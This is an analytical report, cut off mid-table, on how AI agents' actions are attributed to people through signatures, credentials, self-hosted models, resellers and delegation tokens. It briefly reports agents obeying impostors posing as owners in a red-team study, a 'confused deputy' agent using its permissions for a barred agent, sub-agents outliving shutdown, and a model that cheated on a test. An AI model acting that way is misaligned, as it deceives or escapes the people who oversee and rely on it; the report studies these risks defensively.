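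Google has since begun signing requests too, and its *Changelog* (2026) dates its instructions for websites to 4 May. According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, the company signs only some requests from its Google-Agent, and sites should keep checking IP addresses, host names and user-agent strings. Google also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer a request before checking its signature, then penalise the sender's later requests if the check fails. That works against a scraper that returns every day, but not against somebody who needs only one page or purchase.

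### Stolen credentials

A stolen credential is genuine, so it passes every check it would pass if its owner used it. What the thief took determines which log records the wrong party.

If a thief copies the deployer's private signing key, the thief's own agent can sign requests as the deployer's agent. The booking site then records the deployer as the source of requests that never passed through its systems. If the thief instead copies the API key for a customer's account with the deployer, the thief's agent runs on the deployer's machines and the deployer signs its requests as usual. The booking site correctly records the deployer as the source, but the deployer's log wrongly names the customer. An investigator who combines these records will identify the victim as the person responsible, even though every company involved followed the rules.

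Theft of customers' keys is probably the more common of the two, because customers hold far more keys than deployers do and often protect them poorly. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), developers wrote 28.65 million new secrets (API keys, passwords and certificates) directly into public code on GitHub during 2025. That was 34% more than the year before, the largest annual jump GitGuardian has recorded. GitGuardian also found that code written with AI assistance leaked secrets at roughly twice the normal rate. Leaked credentials for AI services rose by 81% to over 1.27 million, according to a report on the same study by daily.dev, a news aggregator for developers.

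These figures measure exposure, not theft. Some of the secrets will have expired or belonged to test accounts, and nobody knows how many of them criminals found. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for finding leaked secrets. But even if criminals obtained only one in a thousand of the leaked AI credentials in usable form, their activity would be logged under the wrong customer's name in over a thousand accounts.

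The theft leaves traces. The customer may see a bill for work nobody in the company ordered, and the deployer may notice requests at odd hours or from unfamiliar places. A stolen signing key leaves less evidence, because a Web Bot Auth signature doesn't depend on the sender's address. Honest agents can move between networks without losing their identity, but a thief's requests also verify from anywhere. A site that also compares the sender's address with the company's published list could catch the thief, which is a reason to keep checking addresses even after a company signs all its requests. The address check doesn't help with agents that run on their operators' own computers.

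### Keys that work for anyone

Most API keys are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Someone who copies a key leaves the original with its owner, so nothing appears to be missing. A reusable Web Bot Auth signature also works for whoever presents it until it expires, and Meunier and Major forbid sites and agents from treating one as a long-term pass.

A private signing key is better protected in one respect, because it is never sent with the request. Someone who sees the traffic can copy a signature but can't work out the key. The key can still leak from wherever the company stores it, and if it is stored as an ordinary file, a copy works on any machine.

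Tying the key to a device removes that possibility. A chip in the device holds the key and signs on request without releasing it, so a thief who copies every file on the computer still cannot sign from elsewhere. An attacker who controls the computer can make the chip sign, but only while that control lasts. The log would also show the right machine, although not the right person. But checking a signature on every request takes computing time, so a busy site may check once and then issue a session token that the agent presents from then on. Unless the site also ties that token to the device, it is another bearer token that a thief can steal.

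### How long a stolen credential works

Expiry and revocation both end a credential's usefulness, and whichever comes first decides how long the thief has. If L is the credential's remaining lifetime when the thief takes it, and R is the time from the theft until the owner has it revoked, the usable time is

T = min(L, R).

Suppose that owners notice a theft after 30 days and revoke the credential at once:

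| Stolen credential | Remaining lifetime (L) | Time to revocation (R) | Usable time (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, stolen when new | 1 hour | 30 days | 1 hour |
| One-year key, stolen when new | 365 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| One-year key, stolen 10 days before it expires | 10 days | 30 days | 10 days |

The thief can use the new key for 720 times as long as the new token. Noticing the theft after two days would cut the key's usable time to two days, but faster detection would make no difference to the token unless the owner noticed within the hour. Short lifetimes therefore protect owners even when they aren't watching for theft, which is most of the time for most owners.

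Software that uses one-hour tokens usually holds a longer-lived credential for obtaining new ones. If the thief takes that too, this protection is weaker, because L is then the lifetime of the longer-lived credential. An agent can also place many orders within an hour, so a spending limit on the account may help more than a shorter token.

Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism. A company that discovers that its signing key was stolen removes the public key from its directory, but sites that have stored a copy of the directory keep accepting the key until that copy expires. Meunier and Major give an example of a directory that sites may store for 24 hours, which would stretch the 30 days in the table to as many as 31. If the directory is unreachable, sites must keep their stored copy, since otherwise an outage at one company would lock out its agents everywhere. Meunier and Major call shorter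 signature lifetimes the only faster remedy. Shorter lifetimes limit the reuse of a copied signature, but a thief who has the private key can make new signatures for as long as sites accept the key.

In practice, the bigger problem is that owners often never revoke leaked credentials. GitGuardian reports that remediation is not keeping up with leaks, and The Hacker News (2026) calls remediation the industry's continuing weakness. According to daily.dev's summary of the report, 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026. For those credentials, R is more than three years, so only expiry can stop a thief, and a key with no expiry date works indefinitely.

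### Borrowed logins and false owners

A borrowed login involves no theft. If the woman in Oslo gives the agent her password for the booking site, she has agreed to what it does there. The site's log correctly identifies her account but doesn't show that an agent used it.

If a customer lets an agent log in as her and later complains that it booked the wrong week, the site has only her word that an agent was involved. A customer who had simply changed her mind could say the same. She also can't give the agent less access than she has, or withdraw its access without changing her own password. Six of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* send user-agent strings like Chrome's from home or local IP addresses, so once they have logged in as a customer, the way they type and move the pointer may be the only difference left.

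If an agent logged in as the customer and also signed as the deployer's agent, the site could record both identities. The signature still wouldn't show that the customer had given permission, because Meunier and Major leave delegation (how one party authorises another to act for it) to later specifications. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents declare in each request who they are, which person they represent and what they intend to do. A careless operator's software could add this declaration automatically, which would settle many ordinary disputes. A thief with the customer's password would enter false information, so the site would still need confirmation from her, perhaps through a device she had registered earlier.

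People can also pose as an agent's owner. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers tried to make agents misbehave in a live laboratory environment. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. One of the paper's eleven case studies concerns a false owner, and the paper lists vulnerability to identity spoofing among the observed failures. It concludes that a displayed identity should not count as verified authority.

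An impostor doesn't need to steal an agent's credentials if the agent accepts the impostor's instruction and acts on it. The agent's requests then carry its real credentials, and every outside log leads to the owner. Only the record of who gave the instruction could clear the owner, and that record may list the impostor under the owner's name. The study shows that securing an agent's credentials doesn't ensure that its instructions come from someone authorized to give them. It was a search for weaknesses in six named agents built on two models, so it can't show how often this would happen elsewhere, and the agents withstood some of the other attempts at manipulation.

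### Mass-produced identities

In a Sybil attack, one party controls many identities in a system that treats each one as a separate party. Each identity has its own key and passes its own check, and the attacker doesn't forge or steal anything.

Suppose a site allows each agent identity 100 page requests an hour. An operator with 500 identities can make 50,000 requests an hour, and the site's log will show 500 visitors that each stayed within the limit. The operator can also defeat a rating system by having the identities recommend one another and discarding any that acquires a bad record. Counting identities would not tell a regulator how many people use agents.

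In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, and warn that swarms of cloned agents could manipulate markets and escape reputation systems. These identifiers are decentralised, so anyone can create one from a public key without asking a registrar. Ramil and colleagues reject using a registrar to limit how many identities each applicant gets, because agents are copied and retired at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another and share no registrar.

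Ramil and colleagues propose to bind each agent cryptographically to a human who is responsible for it. This is the right kind of remedy, since people are much scarcer than keys, but it works only if one person can't easily obtain many identities. They leave authenticating people to existing systems such as OAuth, the protocol behind many "log in with" buttons. Somebody with fifty email accounts can have fifty of those logins, each with its own agents. A bank's identity check would tie agents to people far more reliably, but it would exclude people without identity documents, and the bank would learn which agents its customers run. Ramil and colleagues also want owners to pledge money against their agents' actions, which makes a large swarm expensive even when nobody knows who owns it.

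Web Bot Auth does less against Sybil identities, the many identities a single operator can create. Meunier and Major require sites to ignore optional additions to a key's address, so that one set of keys can't appear under endless variations of the same address. But an operator can still get a new identity by using a new address. A site can remove much of the advantage of doing this by giving unfamiliar identities low limits until they have behaved well for some time. These limits also restrict honest newcomers, and they will affect a small company with a new agent more than they affect Google. A patient attacker can also prepare identities months in advance.

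IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an alternative draft, would let a site limit how many requests a single bot makes without being able to link its visits. This privacy protection also rules out lists of banned bots and audits of a bot's behaviour, because both depend on recognising the bot later. A site concerned mainly with overload might accept this tradeoff, but a bank trying to trace fraud could not.

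Investigators can still link Sybil identities by what they share. If someone registers five hundred agents in the same week, pays for them with one card and sets them to the same task, an investigator who can see the registrations and payments can group them fairly easily. A website operator usually can't see those records, only that the agents run similar software, which thousands of unrelated customers may also be using.

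### What signing makes harder

Supporters of signing can fairly argue that it doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. Copying ChatGPT-User's name takes one line of text, but stealing a company's private key takes a break-in or a serious mistake by the company, and gives the company a strong reason to investigate. Most software that now copies a well-known name would presumably not go to that trouble for a few web pages.

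The benefit of signing depends on how sites treat unsigned requests. As long as Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, a site can't reject an unsigned one that uses the name. An impersonator can leave out the signature and face only the checks that existed before, so signing half of the traffic gives much less than half of the protection. Once a company signs everything and announces that it does, a site can reject any unsigned request that claims to come from it.

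Signing has no effect on an agent that claims to be an ordinary browser. Wang and colleagues accept that signatures give a stronger guarantee of identity than other declarations, but consider voluntary schemes ineffective for agents that don't identify themselves. Most web requests are unsigned, so a missing signature isn't evidence of evasion, and Meunier and Major warn sites against drawing any conclusion about a sender from it.

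Signed identities may help investigators most by forcing impersonators to use the real company's service. Someone who wants to appear as a well-known company's agent but can't forge its signature needs an account there, either stolen or opened under a false name. This doesn't help the website, which still receives an unwelcome request, now with a valid signature. But a forged user-agent string leaves little evidence beyond a network address, while an agent on the company's service can also leave a record with the deployer.

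## Agents run on open-weight models without a provider

When an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her own computer, there is no deployer to give her an account, store her instructions, monitor the agent or attach an identifier to its requests. If the card thief had booked the flight to Lisbon this way, the booking site would still have a record of the fraudulent order, but no other company would have a record of the instruction behind it.

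The model's developer can't take the provider's place. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), it can no longer monitor use, ban a user or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The loss is permanent because anyone can copy the files and pass them on. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training.

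Honest operators have reasons besides confidentiality to self-host. AISI mentions that they can adapt the model to their own work, and that nobody can change or retire it without their consent.

Websites still receive the agent's requests, and an activity log may also survive, since Chan and colleagues note that the software frameworks for building agents already record some of what an agent does. But the log is on the operator's machine, so she decides whether to keep it. The agent sends no traffic to the companies that run advanced models, and the experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* trusted that traffic more than any other signal.

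### Own hardware, rented machines and hosting companies

Many agents built on open-weight models run on somebody else's computers, and how much an investigator can learn depends on whose.

| Where the model runs | Who has an account record | Who can see the agent's inputs and outputs | What an investigator could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own hardware | Nobody, as far as the model is concerned | Operator | Records from the websites the agent used; the internet provider's subscriber record; the computer itself |
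| Rented cloud machine | Cloud company | Operator; the cloud company normally sees only that the machine is in use | Name on the account, payments, times of use, network addresses |
| Hosting company that sells access to the model | Hosting company | Operator and hosting company | All of the above from the hosting company, plus its logs if it keeps any |

A hosting company is a deployer, but its bans are weaker than those of a company that alone controls a closed model (one whose weights are private). A customer banned by one host can take the same work to another host or download the weights.

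The developer of an open-weight model can use its licence to keep some control over companies that host the model. TechInformed reports that the licence for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The requirement doesn't cover internal use. Moonshot could in principle ask those businesses to keep logs, but it has no comparable control over an operator who runs the model for her own use.

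Low prices also draw ordinary users to hosts. AISI put the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same amount of text cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. Someone who wants a cheap agent can pay per request and has little reason to buy a server. Those who buy one probably have heavy workloads, confidential data or activity they want to conceal.

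### What fits on which machine

To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its parameters in the machine's fast memory. The memory they take up, in bytes, is

M = N × b / 8,

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits that store each one, and 8 is the number of bits in a byte. A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 30 × 4 / 8 = 15 GB. One with 1.05 trillion needs 525 GB. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

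| Parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 1.05 trillion | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 525 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card can hold the smallest of these models at 4 bits. The middle one would fit on a server with eight 80 GB data-centre cards (640 GB in total), and Kimi K3 would need three such servers. Few hobbyists would buy even one server, but a company or a moderately funded criminal group could buy or rent one.

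Each agent also needs working memory for its instructions, the pages it has read and its own notes. Several agents can share one copy of the parameters, so the number that fit at once is roughly the memory left after loading the parameters, divided by the working memory each agent needs. Suppose each agent takes 3 GB, though the real figure varies a lot with the model and the length of the task. The gaming card then has room for (24 − 15) / 3 = 3 agents, and the server for (640 − 525) / 3, or 38. Agents on the same machine also share its processing power, so each one slows down as others join.

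Even three agents can do harm, because they can run around the clock on one desktop computer. If each tried one fraudulent purchase every ten minutes, they would make 432 attempts a day. But a campaign that needs thousands of agents in conversation at the same time takes a roomful of servers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable models are still available only through deployers, as they were when Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024, but open-weight models now reach similar capability within months.

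The broadest comparison comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient, because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months.

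Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests, and the leading closed labs don't always release their best models.

AISI measured only skill at cyberattacks. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On the networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro probably lagged by more than seven months on the main network, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5,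 which was seven months older and not the best closed model at cyberattacks even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, gives the newest cyber figure. It puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. The comparison uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index, built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model constructs exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

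| Published | Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, across many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture | About 7 months |
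| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber benchmarks, mostly building exploits | 6 to 7 months |

The rows use different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October. They are also little help in judging how much a few months matter. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. On a separate benchmark of 41 flaws in the software behind Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the strongest models did so about half the time. So at that point closed models could do some things that Kimi K3 could not have done with any amount of hardware. The simulated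 network had no defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the test makes every model look more capable than it is.

On some tasks, open-weight models may not lag behind closed ones at all. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the Israeli security firm A Security tested two open-weight models and five closed ones in November 2026 on finding flaws it had planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and the best closed model each found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so that gap is a single flaw. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Every model also worked inside A Security's own system of four agents, which may have evened out their abilities. I think the test shows only that open-weight models can keep up on a well-defined task with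 good software around them.

All these lags are for the best open-weight models, which need a server. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. A newer model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, fits this finding. It has 35 billion parameters, which take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits, and it scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3. Qwen's score is for the version that Alibaba hosts, and a 4-bit copy might do slightly worse.

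A deployer that checks its customers' identities before giving them a powerful model therefore gains time. After about half a year, a group with a server can probably do much of the same work without an account, and after about a year, so can someone with a gaming computer. Defenders can use the delay to repair software. The delay helps less against harms that last year's models could already enable, which include most ordinary fraud.

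### An agent with no issuer

A deployer that issues an identifier for a hosted agent can also answer questions about the agent. A self-hosted agent has no issuer except its operator. Even if the operator signs the agent's requests with her own key, a site has only her word for who she is and what the agent is for.

Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could certify identifiers for such agents. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that automatically gives websites free certificates and helped make encrypted connections common. With similar free tools, an honest operator could be visible without a deployer. But Let's Encrypt only confirms that an applicant controls a domain, which software can check in seconds. Confirming who is behind an agent requires an identity check, which is slower, costs more and puts off some people who chose self-hosting for privacy.

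They also suggest that operators' legal liability for harm their own agents cause could depend partly on visibility measures. This would give companies that expect to be held responsible for their agents' mistakes a reason to adopt such measures, but not operators who expect never to be found.

Current work on governance mostly leaves out noncompliant actors who run open-weight models themselves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, divides agent systems into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent; in the second, several organisations share agreed rules; in the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A stranger's self-hosted agent belongs in the third tier, where an organisation must rely on shared infrastructure it doesn't control. But the framework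 assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents involved, and it doesn't examine people who break the rules they agreed to. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of advanced models so far doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What cloud companies could notice

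Operators who want to run many agents usually have to rent machines, so Chan and colleagues suggest oversight through cloud companies. A cloud company would look for customers who use large amounts of computing power and work out whether they are running agents. If they are, it could ask for proof that they have adopted visibility measures. Chan and colleagues focus on large deployments because running many agents multiplies what one operator can do, and because heavy use is easy to notice.

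A cloud company can see the size of a customer's bill more easily than it can work out what the customer is running. A language model that answers a shop's customers puts much the same load on a machine as one that writes to scam victims. The company would have to rely on what the customer says or look more closely at the machine's traffic and contents.

Small deployments would escape notice. The 38 agents in the example above fit on one server, which many small businesses might rent, so a threshold low enough to include it would also cover many ordinary businesses. The three agents on the gaming card involve no cloud company at all. Cloud companies also see only their own customers, so none would know the full size of an operation spread across several.

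A regulator of computing power could track large users the way the US commodity trading regulator tracks large traders. That agency collects identifiable information about traders above a certain size so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers, as Chan and colleagues mention in discussing access to logs. But a computing regulator that did this would hold a register of who runs what and where.

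That adds to an already high privacy risk. Cloud companies that monitor how customers use their machines may be able to infer sensitive things about them, and a handful of companies dominate the market. Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society, and that a cloud company with poor security could expose the data it collected to attackers. They suggest spreading custody of the records among several parties and publishing more about government requests for them. These precautions would limit abuse but also make investigators wait longer for answers.

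The proposal seems worthwhile only for very large deployments, where it would affect few customers and the possible harm is greatest. It would do almost nothing about one person using a single agent for one dangerous task.

### Evidence of actual misuse

There is far more published evidence of what open-weight models can do than of crimes committed with self-hosted agents. AISI's study and the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI report simulated attacks and no real victims. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but their findings about its safeguards come from simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that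 the testing company Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks in an evaluation.

The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026.

The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Deployers can find misuse of hosted models in their logs and report it, but when a criminal runs the model at home, nobody else has logs to check, and the victim may not know that an agent was involved.

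A case is most likely to be discovered if the police trace the operator some other way, such as through a payment or delivery address, and seize the computer. If the agent's software kept its usual log, they could then read every instruction the agent received and every step it took.

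## Actions passed through people, resellers and other software

Even when an operator uses a hosted model and the deployer logs everything, the operator can stay hidden by acting through an intermediary, meaning a person, account, reseller or program that stands between the agent and the party trying to identify it. Suppose the agent of the woman in Oslo finds the flight to Lisbon, but a clerk at a travel agency books it. The booking site receives the clerk's login and the agency's card details. Any identifier the agent attached to its work reaches the clerk's inbox but not the booking site.

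A login, signature or network address usually identifies only the party at the other end of a connection. An intermediary passes what it receives from one party to another under its own name, which may be genuine, so nobody has to forge or steal anything. The site is misled only if it assumes that the sender of the request also decided on the action. That assumption is often wrong in ordinary business, where assistants book for their managers and departments share accounts, so a site can't treat an intermediary as a sign of evasion.

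What each party sees depends on the intermediary's position. The table applies to hosted models. If the model is self-hosted, nobody has the deployer's view.

| Route | Deployer sees | Intermediary sees | Service provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person submits what an agent prepared | Account that gave the instruction; agent's inputs and outputs | Agent's output and where it was sent | Person's name or login; finished work |
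| Reseller or pooled account | Reseller's account; every request, but not whose it is | Who paid, and usually the requests too | Agent's requests, and perhaps the deployer's name |
| Agent in a customer's browser session | Customer's account with the deployer; agent's steps | Browser handles the whole session but may store only a list of pages | Customer's login |
| Agent that starts or hires other agents | Only the agents it runs itself | First agent has the original instruction and the replies it received | Last agent in the line |

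### A person who submits an agent's work

The person who passes on an agent's work is often its operator. For example, a freelancer might have an agent write a program, then send it to the client under his own name. The client can't detect the agent by technical means because the agent never sends the client a request. The client can only examine the work or ask the freelancer to explain it.

The best-documented case is that of North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs at American companies under false identities to earn money for their government. Anthropic (2025) found that a group of them relied on its model Claude for most of what their jobs required. In one of Anthropic's simulated examples, a worker asks what a smiley in a colleague's message means. Building the visible parts of websites made up 61% of the group's use, other programming 29%, and preparing for job interviews 10%.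 About 80% of the use was consistent with holding a job.

Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude. That may be true of the accounts it examined, but it may not hold for North Korean workers in general, because a worker who programs well would use Claude less and be harder to notice. Much of the use was also a person asking a chat assistant for help rather than an agent acting with little supervision. Either way, the employer receives the work from someone it believes to be an employee.

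Anthropic could see the requests, but a request to fix a web page looks much the same whoever sends it, so the company needed outside information to identify the accounts. It found the first ones through public reporting on the scheme, and more through intelligence that other organisations shared privately.

Many of the workers needed a second intermediary, an American who kept the employer's laptop at home. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, a May 2026 announcement, describes a case in Nashville. Companies shipped laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", a real person whose identity the conspirators had stolen, to the homes of Matthew Knoot. A North Korean in China worked on them remotely, while the companies believed Andrew M. was working in Nashville. The companies paid more than $250,000 for about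 a year's work, and Knoot received $15,100, or roughly 6% of that.

Other schemes were much larger. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes one that used more than 80 stolen identities to get jobs at over 100 companies and brought in more than $5 million. Its American helpers hosted hundreds of laptops. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* reports 68 stolen identities and 309 defrauded US businesses. Some intermediaries supplied identities instead of hosting laptops. The defendant in the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* sold stolen American identities to workers who used them to get hired at 40 companies.

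The April and May announcements describe the same kind of fraud as Anthropic's documents. But the announcements don't mention the workers using AI, and Anthropic doesn't name the employers, so the documents don't show that any particular worker used both a laptop host and Claude.

### Resellers and pooled accounts

A reseller stands between the operator and the deployer. Many resellers are legitimate, such as a company that builds a product on another company's model and sends all its customers' requests through one account. The deployer knows the company but not its customers. This can undermine bans and country restrictions, which rely on the account holder being the user.

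In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of obtaining access to Claude through commercial proxy services. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but these services resell Claude and other models through networks of fraudulent accounts. The companies allegedly wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation.

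Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, though some were presumably far more active than others. A busy programmer could easily match that average, so a deployer that examines one account at a time might find nothing odd.

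Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests in coordinated bursts. Request metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans, and saw nearly half the campaign's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

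Anthropic has stronger evidence about the accounts' activity than about who was behind them. It can count exchanges on its own systems, but it inferred the link to three competitors from data it has not published. It also used the post making the accusation to argue for restricting chip exports to China. Still, the details it gives are specific enough to make the attribution plausible.

The method also depended on customers sending many similar questions. The proxy services concealed who was asking, but Anthropic could still read every question and see a pattern across tens of thousands of them. Someone who buys access from the same proxy for a single fraud leaves no pattern of that size. The proxy service might know that customer, at least from a payment, but a business built on fraudulent accounts has little reason to keep good records or share them.

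Anthropic has since tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types the fraudsters had exploited most. It also shares technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. Stricter checks make each new account more expensive to open, which should affect a network of 20,000 accounts far more than someone who needs only one.

### An agent in the customer's own browser

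An agent working in a customer's browser doesn't need her password if she has already logged in, because the browser sends her session token with the agent's requests as well as her own. Like a borrowed password, the token identifies her account to the site but doesn't show that an agent is using it.

Chan and colleagues point out that services which authenticate their users can by default attribute an agent's actions to the user. That is enough for many purposes. If an agent orders forty chairs instead of four, the shop knows whom to bill, regardless of any later dispute between the customer and the deployer. The order is still tied to the customer's identity, but the shop doesn't know that an agent was involved.

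Knowing that a user is an AI agent can matter even when everyone is honest. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal identifies the agent as a doctor and gives it access to every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records and adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the information. The doctor overlooks the caveat and may choose the wrong treatment. If the portal had identified the agent and its limits, it could have asked for a human to review the video.

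Reid and colleagues advise organisations to give each agent its own identity and permissions, and a named person responsible for it, rather than let it run on the credentials of the person it works for. An employer can enforce this on its own systems, but a shop can't enforce it on its customers' computers. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is partly about whether a customer's permission is enough for an agent to use a site that objects.

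### Agents that start or hire other agents

A service provider that deals with a sub-agent sees only that sub-agent. An OAuth token can prove that someone has granted the sub-agent access, but Chan and colleagues point out that it doesn't show which agent created the sub-agent.

An operator could hide a harmful task by having an agent divide it into parts that each look harmless. If one deployer runs all the sub-agents, its logs contain the whole task, though it is hard to notice. If the first agent hires agents from other companies, each deployer's logs contain only part of the task.

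An agent can also get around a restriction by asking another agent to act for it. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own permissions to do something for an agent that lacks them. Suppose a company bars its scheduling agent from the payroll files, and the scheduling agent asks the accounting agent for a colleague's salary. The payroll system records a permitted request from the accounting agent. Language models are especially prone to this mistake because their developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction.

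Stopping the first agent may not stop its sub-agents. If the shutdown doesn't reach them, they can keep running unsupervised, and the operator may not know they exist. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass on a shutdown signal, and that sub-agents have a time limit in case the signal fails.

### Authenticated delegation

South and colleagues propose that an agent should carry proof of who authorised it. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets a company such as Google confirm a person's identity to other websites. A company in that role is an OpenID provider. The design uses three tokens:

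- The user's ID token comes from the OpenID provider, which signs it, and represents the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token links the two. The person signs it, and it refers to both of the other tokens and can state what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the person has withdrawn it.

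A booking site that trusts the provider can verify all three before accepting an order. The deployer could act as the provider, and the customer would notice no difference. The design also works for self-hosted agents.

South and colleagues use the signed token for the step from a person to an agent, and a different record for the step from one agent to another. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and passes on the user's restrictions. The accounting agent replies with its precise interpretation of those restrictions, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. The accounting agent can also supply a receipt for what it did. An auditor could use this record later, but a website further along the chain would need some other way to check it.

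If every party signs what it passes on, the website can check the whole chain itself. Suppose the woman's agent hires a second agent that specialises in cheap fares:

1. The woman signs a delegation that allows her agent to buy one flight to Lisbon for Friday, for at most 200 euros.
2. Her agent signs a second delegation, which passes that permission to the fare agent, and attaches the first.
3. The fare agent signs an order for a seat at 180 euros and attaches both delegations.

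The site works backwards. It checks that the fare agent named in the second delegation signed the order, that the woman's agent named in the first delegation signed the second, and that the woman signed the first with a key her provider vouches for. It also checks that no permission has expired and that the price is within both limits. If one party leaves out its signature, the site can establish less:

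| Who fails to sign | What the site can still check | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Her agent authorised the fare agent, which placed the order | Whether any person authorised the purchase |
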